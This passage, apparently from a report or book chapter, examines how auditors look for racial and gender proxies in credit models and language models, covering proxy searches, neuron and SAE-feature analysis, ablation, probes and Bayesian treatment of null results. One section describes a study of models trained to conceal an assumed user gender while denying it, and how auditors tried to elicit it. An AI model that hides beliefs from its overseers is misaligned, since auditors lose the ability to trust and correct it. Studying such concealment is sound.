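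Yeom and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 census and police variables, after removing the variables that directly measured race. The attribute they tested was the difference between the Black and white shares of a community's population. The input most strongly associated with this difference had an association of 0.73, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85 and accounted for a substantial part of the model's output, with an influence of 0.34. Another combination had an influence of 14.5, which is possible because other terms in the model cancelled most of its variation. Removing any single variable would have achieved little, because the others still combined into proxies nearly as strong.

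They got a very different result for the Chicago police department's model of who was likely to be involved in a shooting. They did not have the model itself, so they used records on 290,085 people to train a linear model that reproduced about 80 per cent of the variance in its scores. No combination of inputs whose association with race was above about 0.04 had much influence on the linear model's scores. The weaker associations they did find came mostly from one input, whether the person was recorded as a gang member.

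For such cases, Yeom and colleagues let the analyst exempt one input as a legitimate basis for prediction. The method then ignores a proxy that falls below the thresholds once that input is removed, provided the proxy with the input included is not much more strongly associated with race than the input alone. This condition is needed because adding an input unrelated to race can make a related input a better predictor of race, as the suppressor neuron did in the previous section. With gang membership exempt, the strongest remaining proxy in the Chicago model had an association below 0.033. In the neighbourhood example, exempting N would clear the lender entirely, so the verdict would depend on whether N deserved the exemption.

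The approximate search for proxies took less than a second on both datasets. It raises false alarms but never misses a proxy above the chosen thresholds, so if it finds nothing, the model has no such proxy in the population that the data represent. The proof of this guarantee depends on the model being a weighted sum, which a neural network is not. Searching individual units offers no comparable guarantee.

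### Better use of ordinary variables, or inference of race?

In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on American mortgages with traditional statistical models and with machine learning, and asked who would gain if lenders switched to machine learning. A better model could affect racial groups differently in two ways. It might combine the permitted variables to work out a borrower's race, which they call triangulation, or it might be flexible enough to find relationships between the permitted variables and default that a simpler model misses. They tried to measure how much of the gap in real lending data comes from each.

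A more flexible model can widen the gap in predicted risk between racial groups without inferring anyone's race. Suppose the risk of default rises gently with debt up to some level and steeply beyond it. A straight-line model will average the two slopes. A more flexible model will fit the bend and raise the predicted risk of everyone beyond it, and if one group has more people there, its average predicted risk will rise. This would happen even if nothing else in the lender's data distinguished the groups.

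Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and they attributed the wider differences in interest rates mainly to the models' flexibility. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) reports that an earlier version of their study predicted that more people would get loans, gaps in acceptance would narrow slightly, and interest rates for Black and Hispanic borrowers would rise.

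If they are right, most of that difference does not come from inferring race, so even a perfect search for inferred race would leave most of it unexplained. The balance may be different for a lender with other data. Gillis points out that Fuster and colleagues did not use exactly the variables and methods that real lenders use. Shopping histories or applicants' letters could also reveal much more about a person's group than a mortgage file does.

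### Is it a fallacy to inspect the inputs?

In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card credit line was twenty times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis, a law professor, uses this reply to illustrate what she calls the *input fallacy*, the belief that a lender can make an algorithm non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs.

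To test that belief, she took a well-known set of Boston mortgage applications, with more than 40 variables for each applicant, and tried to predict protected attributes from the rest of the file. She could predict whether an applicant was older or younger than the local median with an AUC of 0.84, and marital status with an AUC of 0.9. The file, which was mostly traditional credit information, also predicted whether an applicant was Black better than postcodes did, so a lender that removed only the postcode would have kept the stronger signal.

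Gillis then trained one model to predict default without using race, and another without using race or the ten variables most correlated with it. The gap between the median predictions for white and minority applicants was smaller in the second model but did not disappear. It was smaller partly because predictions vary less overall when a model has fewer variables.

This second result is weaker evidence than the first. The Boston data do not record defaults, so Gillis simulated them with a model of which applications lenders had rejected, adjusted to match published default rates. If those lenders had discriminated, the simulated defaults would reflect that discrimination, which might explain some of the remaining gap. The predictions of age and marital status don't have this problem, because the data record both. But they show only that the information was available, not that a credit model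 would use it.

Whether a model has reason to use a protected attribute depends on the attribute. Gillis distinguishes attributes that only stand in for something the lender has failed to measure from those that bear directly on repayment. If B borrowers default more often because they have less wealth, a lender who recorded wealth would no longer need N as a clue to group. Age bears directly on repayment because an older borrower may die before repaying the loan. With more data, the model could infer age more accurately and would still have a reason to do so.

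Gillis also argues that excluding race can make disparities worse. Suppose ability is equally common in both groups and able people default less, but discrimination in admissions keeps many able minority students out of college. A model given only college attendance will overestimate the risk of minority borrowers, whereas one that is also given race can correct for this. In the neighbourhood example, however, adding group membership to the model would widen the gap in predicted risk from 1.3 points to 5. Gillis accepts that excluding race can increase or reduce disparities, so she wants regulators to measure the effect.

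The main objection to Gillis's view is that some variables associated with race are also legitimate measures of risk, and that lenders can learn to tell these from mere stand-ins. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a simple statistical test for each input, drawn from case law on employment discrimination. Gillis agrees that correlated variables can be legitimate, and notes that even postcodes contain real information about default, since house prices rise and fall by area. But she doubts that anyone can usually separate this information from the part of a variable that only stands in for race, because nobody has a good model of what causes default.

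The separation is easy with one neighbourhood and reliable data on group, as the table showed. It gets much harder with 40 variables that interact, or when neighbourhood and group both matter. The ten-variable experiment suggests that removing the variables most obviously related to group won't settle the question. Removing too many can also do harm. Gillis cites a lender whose model, which used unconventional data, approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional one, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. A short list of approved inputs could shut out people without a formal credit history, who are disproportionately from racial minorities.

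Gillis proposes that regulators run a lender's pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers and compare the results across groups. This test would reveal the gap in the neighbourhood example, but it would produce the same figures in both rows of the table, so it would not show whether the gap was justified. She also wants the test to show whether similar borrowers get similar terms, but a regulator would first have to decide whether two people who differ only in whether they live in N are similar.

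## What searches of single neurons and features have found

### How a search works

An auditor who searches a network unit by unit has to choose test inputs, score every unit, set a cut-off, inspect the units that pass it and ablate them to see whether the output changes. Each of these steps can make the auditor miss a unit that matters.

The test inputs should differ in the protected attribute and in as little else as possible. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) describes a way to find biased neurons in language models of up to 3 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that are identical except for one demographic attribute. If a neuron responds differently to the two prompts, the attribute must be the reason. But the pairs only test for neurons that respond to the attribute as the prompts express it. If a lender's network infers race from surnames and postcodes, it may use neurons that a prompt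 containing the word "Black" would not activate.

Researchers score units in three main ways. *Selectivity* measures how differently a unit responds to two groups. *Attribution* estimates how much a unit contributes to a particular output, such as the gap between the model's answers for two groups. *Alignment* compares the pattern that a neuron passes on with the direction of a probe trained to recognise the attribute. These measures can identify quite different units, because some neurons may respond strongly to race without affecting the output, while others that do affect it may barely track race.

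An early search by attribution appears in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, where Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for "social bias neurons" in BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that fill in missing words. They gave the models sentences in which the missing word was a group, such as the gender of a "lonely person". For each neuron they raised the activation in 20 steps from zero to its actual value $\bar{w}$ and added up the effect on the gap between the probabilities of two groups, $d_1$ and $d_2$:

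$$\bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\big|P(d_1 \mid \alpha\bar{w}) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha\bar{w})\big|}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

Setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero narrowed the gaps, and doubling their activations widened them. The gap between women and men described with negative adjectives shrank by 23 per cent in the first case and grew by 29 per cent in the second. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made little difference. The highest-scoring neurons therefore contributed to the gap, but 77 per cent of it remained without them.

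The neurons were also very specific. Liu and colleagues found an average of 14.6 neurons in BERT for each ethnic comparison. About 11 of these stayed the same when the researchers reworded the sentence, but almost none did when they changed the pair of groups or the kind of adjective. An auditor who compares Black and white people may therefore learn very little about which neurons matter for other groups.

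One search kept every neuron that scored at least 20 per cent as high as the top one. A rule like this always returns at least the top neuron, and a rule that keeps the top 20 always returns candidates too. With either rule, the auditor can get a null result only by rejecting all the candidates on inspection. A relative cut-off also discards weak signals, however many there are, just as a fixed cut-off on the AUC does.

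The result also depends on which layers the auditor searches. Liu and colleagues compared RoBERTa with a version that other researchers had retrained on text chosen to counter stereotypes. The average number of bias neurons fell only slightly, from 10.35 to 10.06, but their distribution across the 12 layers changed. The share in the first two layers rose from 2.9 to 26 per cent, while the share in the last layer fell from 36.4 to 26.4 per cent. An auditor who searched only the last layer would have thought that retraining had removed over a quarter of the bias neurons.

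Inspecting a unit means reading what it responds to or promotes and deciding whether that amounts to the attribute. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) uses a language model for this in a test of guessing a user's gender from SAE features. The model is instructed to keep only features with strong and explicit signs of gender, such as pronouns and titles, and to leave out weak or indirect associations. Those instructions are reasonable for guessing gender, but in a lending audit they would exclude most proxies.

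Ablation can mislead when units work against each other. *Fairness Pruning* scores neurons by how differently they respond to the two prompts in a pair, regardless of whether the difference favours or harms the group. Zeroing up to 40 of these neurons in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, preserved 99.5 per cent of its general abilities and changed how it responded to demographic attributes. But overall bias could rise or fall, because some of the selected neurons push towards stereotypes and others push against them. If race raises an applicant's score by three points through one neuron and lowers it by three through another, ablating both will leave the score unchanged, and the auditor may conclude that neither matters.

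### Race neurons in three language models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, searched three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, using two datasets. ToxiGen contains machine-generated toxic statements about minority groups, which they sorted by whether the group was Asian, Black, Latino, Native American or Middle Eastern. C-REACT contains 17,281 sentences from hospital notes, with labels that separate direct mentions of a patient's race from indirect cues, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. Only the white, Black and Asian groups had enough patients to study.

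For each model, Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise the group from the running total at the last layer, averaged over the whole text. On ToxiGen the probes were right about 75 per cent of the time, with five groups to choose from. The researchers then ranked the neurons in the last four layers by how closely each neuron's output pattern $v_j$ lined up with the probe's direction $w_c$ for group $c$:

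$$\mathrm{score}(j) = \frac{w_c \cdot v_j}{\|w_c\|\,\|v_j\|}.$$

The researchers inspected each of the top 20 neurons with the *logit lens*, which shows which words a pattern inside a model makes it more likely to write. They kept a neuron only if its top 20 words clearly matched the group. The search covered four of Llama's 32 layers, or one-eighth of its neurons.

The search found neurons for most groups in every model. Some promote group names, and others promote words associated with the groups. One neuron in Llama promotes Chinese surnames such as Huang and Wang, and in all three models some of the neurons aligned with the Native American direction promote "colonial". Most of the neurons responded more strongly to text about the matching group than to text about other groups, although the difference was smaller for the Asian and Native American neurons.

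For the hospital notes, Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on direct mentions of race and on indirect cues. The direct probes led to neurons that promote words such as "Asian" and "African", and the indirect probes led to neurons for places, such as Moscow, Vietnam and the Caribbean. Only four of the 15 indirect-cue neurons in the paper's main results also appear among the direct ones. The indirect neurons for white patients mostly promote Russian and other European words, partly because Russian was the language mentioned most often in those patients' notes. An auditor who used only notes that state a patient's race would have missed most of the neurons linked to language and country.

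For Mistral, the main results list no indirect-cue neurons for Asian patients. Yet when the researchers asked Mistral to guess patients' race from such cues, it guessed wrong for only one Asian patient.

Hu and colleagues used the same guessing task to test whether the neurons affect the models' answers. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Qwen made 36 errors, mostly classifying white patients as Asian, and Mistral made 21, mostly classifying white patients as Black. For the misclassified patients, they reversed the neurons linked to the wrong answer, multiplying positive activations by −5 and negative ones by 5, so that each neuron always subtracted its pattern. Reversing the direct neurons eliminated the original wrong answer in all three models. The new answers were correct for all of Qwen's patients, 75 per cent of Mistral's and about 80 per cent of Llama's.

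Reversing the indirect neurons corrected fewer answers and left some of the original errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that several parts of the network support indirect cues, so other parts compensate when one group of neurons changes. Activation predicted influence poorly here too. In Llama, the indirect Asian neurons were more active than the direct ones but had less effect on the answers.

These results all concern guessing a patient's race, not making a decision about the patient. As in Arora and colleagues' gender test, the model had to name a group, and neurons that promote the word "Asian" can directly affect that answer. When a model has to answer "approve" or "refuse", the same neurons may have no effect, and the ones that connect a surname with a lower score may be in earlier layers that the search did not cover. The intervention was also stronger than ablation, because it reversed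 each neuron's contribution instead of removing it.

### A race feature in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched SAE features instead of neurons. They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and an SAE with about 16,000 features at the middle layer of each. The texts were hospital discharge summaries for patients who had reported their race as Black or white. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mention race. For each summary, the researchers recorded each feature's highest activation, then trained a sparse logistic regression to predict race from those values.

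In both models, the feature with the largest weight responds to "African-American". By itself, it separates Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It also responds to medical conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment. A single feature can evidently carry a fair amount of information about race even when few of the texts state it.

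The feature also affects what the models write. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, then added the feature to the activations. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. Adding a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The models had to explain their answers, but none of the explanations mentioned race.

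The feature for white patients was harder to find. At the middle layer, the candidate features responded to any use of the word "white", as in "white blood cell". Ahsan and Wallace found usable ones only at later layers and could not say why. An auditor who searched only the middle layer for a feature specific to white patients would have reported finding none.

Ahsan and Wallace also found that published descriptions of the features, which were based on general text, could be badly wrong for hospital notes. One feature described as responding to "vehicle maintenance and repairs" actually responded to heart valve replacement. Another, supposedly about highways, responded to blood flow, perhaps because of the word "bypass". They had a language model write new descriptions based on the hospital notes. An auditor of loan applications would likewise need descriptions based on those applications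 before dismissing a feature because of its label.

Ablation gave mixed results. When the smaller model invented patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88 per cent of them were Black. Ablating the race feature reduced this to 46 per cent, and an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64 per cent.

The researchers then tried more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether they were at risk of a condition, or whether to offer them pain medication. They made two versions of each case that differed only in the patient's race and, for the pain task, the name. In all five combinations of task and model, race had a statistically significant effect on how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no". Ablating every race feature they had identified, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, reduced this effect slightly in two of the five combinations and not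 at all in the others. The largest reduction was from 0.51 to about 0.46. Ablating race features in five layers at once worked no better.

Race must have influenced the answers, because nothing else differed, yet an auditor who ablated the race features would have wrongly concluded that the model barely relied on it. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic tasks race may be spread more widely and mixed up with medical concepts. If so, removing it would also damage the medical reasoning.

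### Features that matter without mentioning race

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether a model can lose its stereotypes but still recognise groups. They gave Gemma 2 9B lists of eight names or occupations and had it assign each one a race or a gender. Recognising that a name is typical of a group is legitimate, but assigning a race to "engineer" or "janitor" is a stereotype. The model got the race right for 94.9 per cent of names. To measure stereotyping, they compared the races the model assigned to occupations with an even split among Black, white, Asian and Hispanic people.

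One study scored sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in two ways and, for each score, ablated the top 100 features in each layer. Ablating the features with the highest attribution on matching names to races cut the racial stereotyping of occupations by 34.2 per cent and reduced accuracy on names by only 2.1 per cent. Choosing features by their correlation with race gave much worse results. In one test, accuracy on names fell by 14.5 per cent and stereotyping hardly changed. A search for units that track race would also choose them largely by correlation.

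Shan and Mueller found that the features with the highest attribution respond to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, none of which is obviously about race. They propose that the model associates a formal style with competence, and competence with particular groups. They did not test this explanation separately, but the ablation shows that the features contributed to the stereotyping. An auditor who looked only for features with racial labels would have missed them. A lending model could make similar associations from the writing style of an applicant's letter.

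Attribution is not always the better score. For stereotypes about education, ablating high-attribution features increased the bias by 75.5 per cent, while ablating correlated features reduced it by about 31 per cent. Even for race, the improvement was uneven. Stereotyping fell sharply for engineers and developers but rose for janitors and carpenters. Shan and Mueller studied only one family of models, and assigning a race to a list of occupations is very different from deciding on an individual's application.

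### Why an SAE may lack a working feature

Ahsan and Wallace found several race features in each model, including separate ones for "African" as an ethnicity, for "African-American", and for nationality as suggested by language. This is *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several features. Each covers only some of the relevant texts, so it looks weaker than one feature for the whole concept would.

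In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that stays off when an algebra feature is on. This happens because training rewards the SAE for using few features at a time. Similarly, a feature for Hispanic applicants might stay off in a letter about Mexico if the dictionary has a separate feature for Mexico. An auditor who examined the general feature would see it activate on sensible examples and have no reason to suspect the gaps.

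Tian and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. For each feature, they collected texts that activate it and had a language model write ten similar ones. They define the feature's *sensitivity* as the share of the new texts that also activate it. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with a million. Among 1,347 features that an automated test rated as easy to interpret in one of the largest SAEs, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

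To check that the new texts were fair tests, people compared some that had failed to activate a feature with the originals. They judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 per cent for genuine examples. The figures may still be too optimistic for an audit, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features. In the largest SAEs, this filter and another removed 79 per cent of the sampled features.

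Low sensitivity can make a good feature look useless. Suppose 40 per cent of letters from one group and 5 per cent from another mention something that points to ethnicity. A feature that activates on every such mention has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.40 − 0.05)/2 ≈ 0.68. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 activates on only 8 per cent and 1 per cent of the letters, so its AUC is about 0.54. An auditor with a cut-off of 0.6 would keep the first feature and reject the second.

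A small dictionary may therefore have no feature for the attribute, while a large one is more likely to have features that activate unreliably. The number of features an SAE can use at a time also matters. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which one SAE design recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it could use 20 features at a time but only 23.4 per cent when it could use 50.

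An SAE feature can match the direction of a known feature but never activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a tiny network that represented 22 known features, then trained SAEs on its activations. He counted a known feature as found if some SAE feature closely matched its direction or the opposite direction. All 22 passed, but two of the matching features in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a degraded one, never activated when the known feature was present.

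One cause is that a network may store two features in exactly opposite directions, as the toy models of superposition did. An SAE feature that points towards one of them also counts as a match for the other. But when the other is present, the SAE computes a negative number, which the ReLU turns into zero. Steering with the SAE feature still works, because the auditor can either add or subtract its direction.

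Bal also tested an SAE for GPT-2 small, an old language model, on 83 concepts he chose himself. Only seven had a match, and one of those matches did not work. The test covered one layer of one small model and used a strict definition of a match, so the low count does not show that the model lacks the other 76 concepts.

Information about the attribute can also be in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In the earlier example of 100 neurons that each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, the difference between the groups accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance in those neurons. An SAE could leave out this difference and still reconstruct 99 per cent of their variance. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the activations as $h = \hat{h} + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error, and explain that a researcher who edits a feature should keep $e$ in place, since removing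 it would be a second change to the network. But then any information about race in $e$ also remains, and the network can still use it.

Any of these problems could explain a failed search such as Tripathy and Buckmann's on mortgage applications. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that auditors measure how often a feature activates when its concept is present, and use interventions to check whether absorption explains the cases where it doesn't. These checks can't help an auditor who has found no feature to test.

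### Tests in which the answer is known

To find out how often searches succeed, researchers need models known to use the attribute. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built one for the SHIFT experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier could do well by relying on gender, and it largely relied on it. The researchers ranked SAE features by their effect on the classifier's output. According to Ahsan and Wallace, they then inspected the features by hand and removed those related to gender, such as features for pronouns. The classifier relied less on gender afterwards.

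The search worked here, but conditions were favourable. Biographies are full of pronouns, the researchers knew which attribute they were looking for, and they started from features that affected the output. The same method was much less effective for race in the hospital notes that Ahsan and Wallace studied.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often an auditor could identify the user's gender that a model had been trained to assume and conceal. They trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer every question as if the user were a woman, or as if the user were a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They included ten times as much unrelated conversation in the training data, because a secret can be unrealistically easy to find in a model trained on nothing else. The auditor, a smaller language model,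 received one ordinary question and answer with some information from inside the trained model, and had to guess "male" or "female".

An auditor who guesses at random will be right half the time, so the accuracy overstates the detection rate. If the evidence points to the right answer in a share $s$ of cases and the auditor guesses at random in the rest, the accuracy is $s + (1-s)/2$, which gives $s = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. The last column of the table uses this formula.

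| What the auditor saw | Correct guesses | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 51.8% | 4% |
| The same, plus words linked to active SAE features | 57.6% | 15% |
| The same, plus words from the logit lens | 68.2% | 36% |
| The same, plus descriptions of active SAE features | 85.4% | 71% |

The second and fourth rows use the same SAE at the same layer and differ only in whether the auditor read lists of related words or written descriptions. How an auditor inspects features can therefore matter as much as whether the features exist. When the auditor saw descriptions of features from the original model, which had no secret, it was right exactly 50 per cent of the time.

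Looking inside the model was less effective than having it complete a sentence. When the questions asked directly about the user's gender, the auditor guessed correctly 87 per cent of the time using descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and 95 per cent of the time by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model finish the sentence.

These rates may not apply to an audit of a credit model. Each guess was based on a single exchange, and a real auditor could examine thousands. But the auditor in these experiments knew that the model had a belief about gender and only had to say which. The models also held one fixed belief instead of inferring each user's gender from hints. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that secrets that arise naturally in training may be more widely distributed, and so harder to find, than the ones they trained into these models.

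### How much a null result should change the auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows how the detection rate affects the value of a null result. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model uses race. Let $d$ be the detection rate, meaning the chance that the search finds a unit for race if the model uses it, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, the chance that it finds one if the model does not. After a null result, the probability that the model uses race is

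$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the auditor starts with a 50 per cent probability that the model uses race, and the search has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. If the search detects 60 per cent of models that use race, a null result lowers that probability to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.475), or about 30 per cent. If it detects 95 per cent, the probability falls to 5 per cent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for credit models. The table adds other starting probabilities and two of the detection rates implied by the user-gender experiment, with the same false-alarm rate.

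| Probability before the search | After a null result, if $d$ = 15% | $d$ = 60% | $d$ = 71% | $d$ = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 30% | 23% | 5% |
| 80% | 78% | 63% | 55% | 17% |

If the auditor already has good reason to suspect that the model uses race, perhaps because approval rates differ widely between groups, the model is still more likely than not to use it even after a search with a detection rate of 71 per cent finds nothing.

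The false-alarm rate may also be much higher than 5 per cent in a language model, because the model can have neurons for race whether or not it uses them in a particular decision. If the search finds such a neuron in 60 per cent of the models that use race and 50 per cent of those that don't, finding none lowers the probability that a model uses race only from 50 to 44 per cent.

A second search helps if it can succeed where the first failed. If each search has a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, two independent searches that find nothing lower the probability that the model uses race from 50 to 15 per cent. But if the SAE has no feature for race, searching it again will fail for the same reason, and the probability will stay close to 30 per cent, where the first search left it.

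## Reading the attribute from a whole layer

An auditor who has found no unit for race can next try a probe, which reads the whole layer at once.

### How a linear probe works

The auditor runs applications from people of known race through the network and records one layer's activations for each person. Let $h_i$ be the activations for person $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other. A linear probe estimates the probability that person $i$ belongs to the first group as

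$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the log loss,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a_i\log p_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

usually with a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the sample. The network itself stays fixed throughout.

The auditor then scores the probe on people it has not seen, using the AUC if one group is much larger than the other. All of a person's applications must go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe can score well by recognising the person.

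Suppose the activations follow bell curves with the same covariance matrix $C$ in both groups, and let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the group averages. The best weights are then $w = C^{-1}\delta$, and the weighted sum separates the groups by

$$D = \sqrt{\delta^{\top} C^{-1} \delta}$$

standard deviations. With equally large groups, the accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$. A single neuron separates the groups by its own difference divided by its own standard deviation, which can never exceed $D$. In the earlier example of 100 weak, independent neurons, $D$ is 2, against 0.2 for any one of them. The factor $C^{-1}$ also gives weight to suppressors, which help by cancelling noise in other neurons.

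### What researchers have recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether networks pick up demographic information when their task doesn't require it. They found no suitable public data on credit or hiring, so they used tweets. They trained one network to predict whether a tweet had originally contained a positive or a negative emoji, and another to predict whether it had mentioned another user. They then trained a separate classifier to predict the author's race from the list of numbers that each network computed for a tweet. Its one hidden layer made this classifier more flexible than a linear probe.

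The classifier predicted race correctly 64.5 per cent of the time with the emoji network and 71.5 per cent with the other, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For gender and age it reached about 60 per cent. When the researchers trained the emoji network on data in which race and sentiment were associated, the figure for race rose from 64.5 to 73.5 per cent. Other researchers had predicted the race labels from the words of the tweets and their writers' locations. "Race" here therefore partly means dialect, and Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case for that reason.

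Radiologists widely believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a medical image, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that could. On chest X-rays from datasets they were not trained on, the networks identified patients' self-reported race with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. The researchers could not find out how the networks did this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. The networks usually did almost as well with one-ninth of an image as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

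These networks were trained to predict race, so the result shows only that the images contain the information. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), used a probe to test whether a network trained for another purpose keeps that information. The researchers trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one, which they trained to predict race. With the new layer, the network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.86.

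Not every kind of scan gives this result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart but did much worse on race, especially at other hospitals. Their limited accuracy on race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations.

### A successful probe does not show that the model uses the attribute

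Gichoya and colleagues suggest that medical models appear to use their ability to recognise race, leading to different health outcomes for different groups. Showing that a model uses race takes more evidence than showing that a probe can read race from a layer. Suppose the last layer of a lender's model has two neurons, $h_1 = s + a$ and $h_2 = s - a$, where $s$ measures a person's finances and $a$ is 1 for one racial group and −1 for the other. A probe with weights 1 and −1 computes $2a$ and identifies everyone's race without error, but if the credit score is $h_1 + h_2 = 2s$, race has no effect on it.

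*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument and then shows how little the frozen-network test can reveal. The paper ran the test on four networks that differed only in their earlier training. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two in one of the paper's two datasets.

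| Training before the race probe | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| None (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it could not have learned to detect race in one. Its activations still predicted race as well as those of the disease detectors. Even an untrained network preserves much of the information in its input. An auditor who reports an AUC of 0.78 for a credit model should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy. If the copy scores nearly as well, the score reflects the information in the applications more than what the model learned.

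Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that the disease model used race. They took the four directions along which its activations varied most, checked whether race lined up with disease in any of them, and saw no obvious pattern. But even after they balanced the test data for age and disease prevalence, the model's output for fluid around the lungs differed between Black and white patients, and the model caught 72 per cent of cases among Black patients against 78 per cent among white patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their method could miss weak links. A difference between groups can be easy for a model to use and still account for very little of the variation in a layer, as with the 100 weak neurons.

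A flexible probe's accuracy is also open to doubt because the probe may learn most of the task itself, rather than read the answer from the layer. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The network cannot have learned labels made up afterwards, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task.

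A credit auditor could toss a coin for each postcode and use the results as labels. Suppose a probe predicts race with 84 per cent accuracy, and predicts the coin tosses with 80 per cent accuracy for new applicants from the same postcodes. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 4 points. The probe can evidently learn a label for each postcode, so its accuracy on race need not mean that the network computes anything about race. The result still refutes the claim that the layer contains no trace of race, because anyone who can read the postcode from the layer learns something about race.

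Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the attribute. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on examples chosen so that a grammatical property such as tense could not help. Probes could still recover the property. Similarly, in Elazar and Goldberg's first experiment, positive and negative tweets were equally common in both racial groups, so knowing the author's race would not by itself have helped the network guess the emoji, although it might have helped it interpret words that the groups use differently.

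*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, August 2026) found an attribute in a language model's activations but no sign of it in the outputs. The researchers took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each one twice, once using features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and once avoiding them. Requests with these features generally drew simpler and less formal replies. The researchers then added an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, and the name made no significant difference to the replies.

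Van Koevering and Field also trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. At its best layer, a probe distinguished the two styles with 98.8 per cent accuracy, and men's names from women's with 71.7 per cent. They conclude that the model encodes the gender of the name without using it. That may be right, but the output results for names appear to come from GPT-4 and the probe results from Llama, so neither model is clearly shown to do both. The 98.8 per cent figure also measures how well the probe recognises GPT-4's rewriting, not how well it recognises women. People who rated the requests for realism gave the women's style 3.35 out of 5 and the men's 4.33, so the probe may partly have detected artificial prose.

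### A failed probe does not show that the attribute is absent

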